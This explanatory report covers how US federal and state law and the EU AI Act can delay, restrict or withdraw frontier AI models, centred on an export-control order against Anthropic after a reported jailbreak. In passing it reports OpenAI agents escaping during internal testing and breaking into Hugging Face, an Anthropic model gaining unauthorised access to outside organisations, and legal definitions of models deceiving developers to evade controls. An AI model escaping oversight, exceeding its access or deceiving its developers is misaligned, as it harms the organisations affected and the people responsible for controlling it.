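Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Companies and governments had no agreed scale of this kind in June. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes once the jailbreak works, and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. The draft does not set a score that would justify taking a model offline.

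### An export law and a private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

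BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Nvidia received one in 2025. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This does little to explain why the restriction covered Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

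The other ground is the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties noted that the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether he had done either. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general but not of those that rely on this section.

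The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, that counts as exporting them to India. It is much less clear that anything is exported when the engineer types a question into Fable 5.

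### What exactly was the government controlling?

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the answer depends on whether the government meant to control the model's weights, its dangerous outputs or any use of it.

The law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5 is a hosted model, and its weights never left the servers. A control on the weights would have affected only the foreign Anthropic employees who worked with them directly, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, and ordinary users would not have noticed it.

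A control on dangerous outputs would fit the government's stated concern more closely. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points out that he didn't identify the controlled items that the outputs would help to build. Most of what Fable 5 produces, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, has nothing to do with weapons. Rozenshtein thought that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous outputs from the rest.

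The remaining reading is that the letter controls any remote use, which is how Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review interpret it. This reading has the weakest support in past practice. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company does not export its software by letting foreigners use it over the internet, provided they cannot download the program and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that exporting software means transferring the software itself, and a remote user gets only the results of running it. For example, someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but does not receive the model's weights.

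The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat one.

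Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, when he had only Anthropic's description of the order. Lawyers who wrote after the letter became public were more sceptical, and their doubts deserve more weight because they could compare the letter's wording with the regulations.

### The bill on remote access

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill already before Congress, would remove much of this doubt by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the 2018 Act. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

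The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026.

Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department lacked this power in June, since otherwise the House would have had no need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a disputed power. The bill applies only to items that the 2018 Act already covers, so the department would still have to show that an AI model is such an item.

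On 16 November 2026, BIS also issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent out computing power. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to organisations based in China or certain other countries. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without overturning it. The licence requirement still applies to physical chips crossing a border, so the rule does little to support the argument that a conversation with a hosted model is an export.

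### The power in practice

The episode shows that one cabinet secretary can hold this power more or less alone. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences, but none of them had to sign Lutnick's letter. No export restriction applied to the two models until the letter arrived, so the order was based on an official judgement about risk rather than a breach of the rules.

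The standard of proof was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. It is not known what evidence Lutnick had or how he weighed it. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which made the case against its models hard to answer before they went offline.

Access to the models ended about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter. The shutdown required Anthropic's cooperation, since the company ran the models and chose to obey at once. Anthropic did not bring a legal challenge, which would have taken longer than the talks that ended the restriction.

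The order named one company and only foreign users, but its effects were much wider. Americans also lost access, as did the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been relying on Fable 5. Companies that used the models in their own software might also have had legal duties. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that using an automated tool to send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model could count as a deemed export. Anthropic's older models stayed online, as did the rival models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities.

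The order had no end date. Lutnick set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the company got its models back by negotiating instead. He can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. His final letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane is not a neutral observer, because the law firm represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

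Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export. The government still has the power that took the models offline, but its legality is unsettled. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

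## Must a company now get permission to release a frontier model in the United States?

No federal law requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and President Trump's 2026 executive order on the subject disclaims any such requirement. But in practice, federal officials have influenced when some leading models reached customers and who received them first. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. California and New York have passed frontier model laws that require companies to disclose risks, but these laws do not let officials block a release.

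### The review process on paper

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control directive against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order deals mostly with protecting government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities from hacking, but Section 3 covers new AI models. Under that section, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had 60 days to design a review process. The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

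The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The agencies set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting CISA and White House advisers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the EU AI Act's published criteria. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model whose main danger was that it could help someone design a pathogen would apparently fall outside the process.

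Developers cannot opt out of the designation (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A developer might not learn the result, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". If a developer has not shared its model, the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could use the model like any other customer.

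The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Plover, plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last.

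Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and another part of the order preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the export law used against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer if officials pressed it to delay a launch.

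The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI have separate agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, partners since 2024, according to the technology site Doolpa. Doolpa also cites reports that the companies will give CAISI versions without guardrails so that it can measure what the models can do. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, quotes the official announcement as saying that the agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI can examine models before and after release, but these agreements are also voluntary and are not known to give it a veto.

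### The hold on GPT-5.6

Officials influenced access to frontier models before the order existed. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier version of Mythos that the company had withheld from general release.

OpenAI announced in the first week of June that it would comply with the new order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Three weeks later it showed officials GPT-5.6 and its launch plans. At their request, it released the model on 26 June only as a limited preview. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on X and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

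Accounts differ on how much officials decided. OpenAI's announcement described trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that it sent officials a list. But Altman's remark to staff about customer-by-customer approval suggests that officials made the final decision. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes about 20 government-approved organisations, none of which OpenAI named. Officials who can remove names from such a list control who uses the model, rather than just being told who does.

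On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. No law had prevented OpenAI from launching in June. The framework under the executive order was unfinished, so there was no settled procedure for how long the hold would last or what tests the model had to pass.

### The framework that remains unpublished

In early July, the White House was negotiating the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 赵's *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites a Financial Times report that the talks covered how long a review should take and which models should count as frontier. CAISI and the NSA would both have important roles, and officials planned to clarify who could use advanced models at home and abroad. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards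 for advanced AI releases* (2026) says an announcement was possible within a week.

The framework took longer to finish. On 29 July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed as open questions the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finished the framework in August but had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is not known to have been published since.

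Some companies have seen the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these are the large companies, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Until it is, a smaller developer cannot easily tell whether its next model is likely to be covered, or what would happen if it declined to take part.

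### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first major release after the administration finished the framework. OpenAI had rated the model Critical for hacking, so it was the kind of model the order was meant to cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged launch that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying customers "over the coming days". Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the first users were businesses. The version for general customers refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a program that shows a vulnerability can be exploited.

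This looks like the sequence in the executive order, but OpenAI presented it as its own decision. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's own tests and protections at length but does not mention a government review. In June, however, OpenAI had openly attributed the limits on GPT-5.6 to the government. Officials most likely did not ask for a delay this time, although a confidential review under the framework is also possible.

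According to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI pulled a planned release at the end of September because of security worries, probably delaying GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google opened one version of Gemini 4, Carbon, only to selected users in October and released another, Neon, on 18 November. There is no public record of officials asking to delay any of these models or formally clearing one.

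The White House publicly endorsed self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met Trump and signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

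The commitment has no step at which the government approves a model, but it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads this as leaving room for a tougher federal system. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the commitment was only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

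### Is it a licence in all but name?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. They have also shown, with the export-control directive, what can happen to a company that resists. On this view, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 because it had just seen the government take its main rival's models offline.

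Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that Congress never authorised a system for controlling releases, and that outsiders cannot see how the current one works.

The White House says it does not approve releases. The order's disclaimer and the September commitment both support this, since the commitment would make little sense if the government believed it was already licensing models. Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate. They sell to federal agencies, and OpenAI's own tests had shown that its models were becoming much better at hacking.

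The timing fits Conner's argument only partly. OpenAI agreed to take part in government reviews a week before the directive, so fear of the directive can't explain that decision. But two weeks after the directive, OpenAI postponed a launch, which is a much larger concession than letting officials test a model. Kessler's July warning to companies that stay out of the voluntary process also makes it harder to dismiss the threat as imagined.

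The best test would be for a developer to refuse a request to delay a covered model and release it anyway. If the government did not retaliate, the process would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. If an export-control letter arrived the next day, Conner would be right. No developer has publicly tried this. The nearest case is Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 in June, which officials answered with the directive within hours. But Fable 5 was already on the market, and officials were reacting to a particular jailbreak. The case therefore shows that they will act against a released model they consider dangerous, but not that they would punish a company simply for skipping the review.

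The text of the framework would also help, especially if it showed whether officials approve or reject a model after a review and what happens if they don't finish within the 30 days. The messages between OpenAI and the government about GPT-5.6 would help too. Officials were exercising a licensing power if they rejected customers whom OpenAI wanted to include or set conditions for the wider launch, but the word "licence" is too strong if they made suggestions and OpenAI accepted them.

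On the public evidence, Conner's description fits June and July better than the autumn. In those months, officials decided when two leading companies could offer their best models to the public. By September, OpenAI could release a more dangerous model within days, with no visible sign that it had waited for an answer. The Commerce Department can still send another letter, so a cautious company would want to know before launch that officials have no objection. Lawyers have begun to plan on that basis. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

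### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments made it similar to the Californian law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
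|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
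| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

Neither law gives an official the power to refuse a release or order a model withdrawn. A company in California must publish its report by the time it releases the model, but nobody has to approve the report. The company could accurately describe a serious risk, explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and release the model.

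SB 53 comes closest to blocking a release when a company's own safety plan rules one out. Large developers must follow their published plans, so releasing the model anyway would break the law. But a developer can change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it releases the model without changing the plan, it risks a fine of up to $1 million. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

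A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on the wording of these plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the rule, it was well placed to defend a narrow reading.

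The reporting duty in SB 53 is also narrower than it sounds, because a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A model's escape from control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model uses it outside a test to get around its developer's controls and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this law only if its models' behaviour counted as this kind of deception, which is debatable.

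California's attorney general is not publicly known to have fined anyone under SB 53, but private plaintiffs have cited the law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law, and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments removed this ban. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, but the office cannot veto a release.

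### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most objectionable ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also told the communications and consumer-protection regulators to consider federal standards that might override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override them directly.

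The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, which the December order had singled out for criticism. It is not publicly known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Those two laws may be harder to challenge. The December order suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. But no federal regulation covers the safety of frontier models, so SB 53 has none to conflict with, and an unpublished voluntary framework would hardly count as one. The interstate commerce argument is stronger because California's rules in effect apply to companies that sell the same model nationwide, though many ordinary state product laws do something similar.

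In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law that would override state rules. Congress has not passed one, and Duball reported at the end of September that lawmakers remained at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation on frontier AI. SB 53 is the only law now in force in the United States that requires developers to publish a safety plan. If the Justice Department got it struck down before Congress acted, the public would have to rely on the companies' voluntary commitments until New York's law took effect.

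## What can the European Union do to keep an AI model or system off its market?

The European Union does not approve frontier models before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, ask its provider to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine a provider that refuses. By early December it had sent companies many questions, but it is not publicly known to have fined anyone or asked for a withdrawal.

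The rules are stricter for AI systems with sensitive uses such as hiring. From December 2027, their makers will have to check them against the AI Act before selling them, and authorities will be able to order a system off the market if it breaks the rules. The Act also bans some uses of AI. The Commission's AI Office supervises models, while national authorities supervise most systems. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls this a hybrid enforcement model.

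### Models need a notification, not an approval

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on those with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

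A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model, which may be months before release. It does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, but it has continuing duties to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

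Most large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission, but signing is not legal proof of compliance.

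The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires each company that signs it to assign four jobs internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who do them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company still decides whether to release the model.

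### Systems need an assessment, usually by their own maker

The AI Act treats particular uses of AI as high-risk in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. According to the European Commission, before a maker sells a high-risk system, it must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. The maker must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

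For most of the listed uses, the maker does this check itself. For example, a company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants would test the tool, write up the results, declare that the tool complies and put it on sale.

Outside assessment is compulsory in fewer cases. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need it, and their makers can assess the systems themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards. For AI in a regulated product, the law on that product determines whether an outside body must assess it or the manufacturer can rely on standards instead.

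The Commission is responsible for a check before release in one case. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is in charge of that assessment and must delegate it to an approved outside body. The assessment would not cover the underlying model or an ordinary chatbot.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

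The delay will still affect some systems after it ends. A hiring tool lawfully on the market before December 2027 will not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling it in the meantime. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design does not change.

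Article 5 of the Act bans some uses outright, and no assessment can make them lawful. The bans cover certain manipulative techniques, social scoring, and systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. On 2 December 2026 the Omnibus added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

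Under the new ban, even the provider of an image generator with a legitimate purpose breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against this. Earlier regulatory action over xAI's chatbot Grok relied on other laws, mainly those on data protection and online safety.

### Questions, tests and a "request" to withdraw

The European Commission's powers over AI models start with *Article 91*, which lets it request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must explain why it wants the information, set a deadline and state the possible fines. The provider must answer and is responsible for any errors, even if its lawyers write the reply.

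If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to test it. The AI Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it.

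The power to stop a model comes from the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with its duties;
- reduce a systemic risk, if testing has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The wording sets no specific condition for a withdrawal. Read literally, it would let the Commission ask for one without first testing the model, and even if the provider had broken no rule. In practice the Commission would need good evidence, since it would have to show that such a drastic measure was necessary and appropriate.

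A provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 93 can face a fine, unlike OpenAI when the White House requested that it limit GPT-5.6. The Commission cannot itself switch off a hosted model, so it relies on the threat of a fine to make the provider comply.

The two sides may settle first. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

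Article 93 includes no emergency procedure, and the Commission seems unlikely to use it as quickly as the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June. A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, and it would not remove copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### What would it cost to refuse?

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The table calculates the maximum fine for two imaginary companies.

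| | Smaller provider | Larger provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual worldwide turnover | €200 million | €20 billion |
| 3% of turnover | €6 million | €600 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | €600 million |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 7.5% | 3% |

The fixed amount and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The actual fine can be lower, and in setting it the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made.

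The same ceiling applies to a provider that refuses to give information, misleads the Commission, blocks a test or ignores a request to withdraw a model. Christoph instead gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. That figure matches the one in Article 99 for misleading information about AI systems, but Article 101 contains no lower ceiling for models. At 1%, the larger company in the table could be fined at most €200 million for hiding evidence, and it might prefer that to a €600 million fine based on the evidence.

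Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

A €600 million fine is about 11 days of the larger company's worldwide sales, so if the company earned a large part of its income in Europe, it might prefer to pay rather than withdraw a model. The Commission could probably fine it again if it kept refusing, but Article 101 does not set out a daily penalty for models.

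The Omnibus does provide daily penalties for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly €2.7 million a day for the larger company and €27,000 for the smaller one. The Office can also order these systems off the market rather than request their withdrawal. The systems it supervises include any that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas like critical infrastructure and border control.

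The AI Office could therefore put more pressure on a chatbot than on the model behind it, but it would first have to show that the chatbot broke a rule on AI systems. Until December 2027, the main such rules are the Article 5 bans and transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. A strong ability to hack computers does not breach either of them.

### How does a country ban a dangerous system?

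According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules on AI systems. Under the Commission's text of *Article 79*, an authority that has reason to think a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights investigates whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act in time, the authority bans or restricts the system in its country, provisionally at first.

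Suppose the Dutch authority finds on Monday 6 March 2028 that a new hiring tool breaks the rules. The tool's maker has until 27 March at the latest to fix or withdraw it. If the maker does nothing, the authority bans the tool in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. If they receive the notice on 27 March, they have until 27 June to object.

If nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices that Article 5 prohibits, the Act treats the ban as justified, and authorities in the other countries must take appropriate action too. If another country or the Commission does object, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. The Dutch ban can take effect before the objection period ends, so other Europeans may get protection months after Dutch users do.

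The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial online copy, limits the procedure to high-risk systems that present a risk, banned systems, and systems that both break the transparency rules and present a risk. The procedure would apply to the hiring tool in the example only if the new high-risk duties covered that tool.

A national authority generally cannot use this procedure against ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, as amended by the Omnibus, the authority must instead send the AI Office a request with evidence. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Italy's unilateral ban on ChatGPT in 2023 used data protection law, which countries can still enforce separately.

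Central supervision keeps 27 authorities from making different demands of the same chatbot. It also leaves a worried country with less power under the AI Act to act alone if the AI Office is slow.

### What has the AI Office done since August?

During the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission describes these as the Office's "first tool of choice" and said in advance that they would continue after August, with formal powers in reserve in case talks were not enough.

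Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies do not have to answer a simple request under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for models. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

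More than 30 providers received these requests, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, were aimed especially at companies that had avoided the voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission revealed that it had sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president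 for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. She could only urge them, because the AI Act does not require companies to have the Commission accept their test results before a release.

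Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, and the Act is unclear about how far its duties cover internal use. The Commission has a stronger argument that the Act applies if a company used the same model in a product already on sale in Europe.

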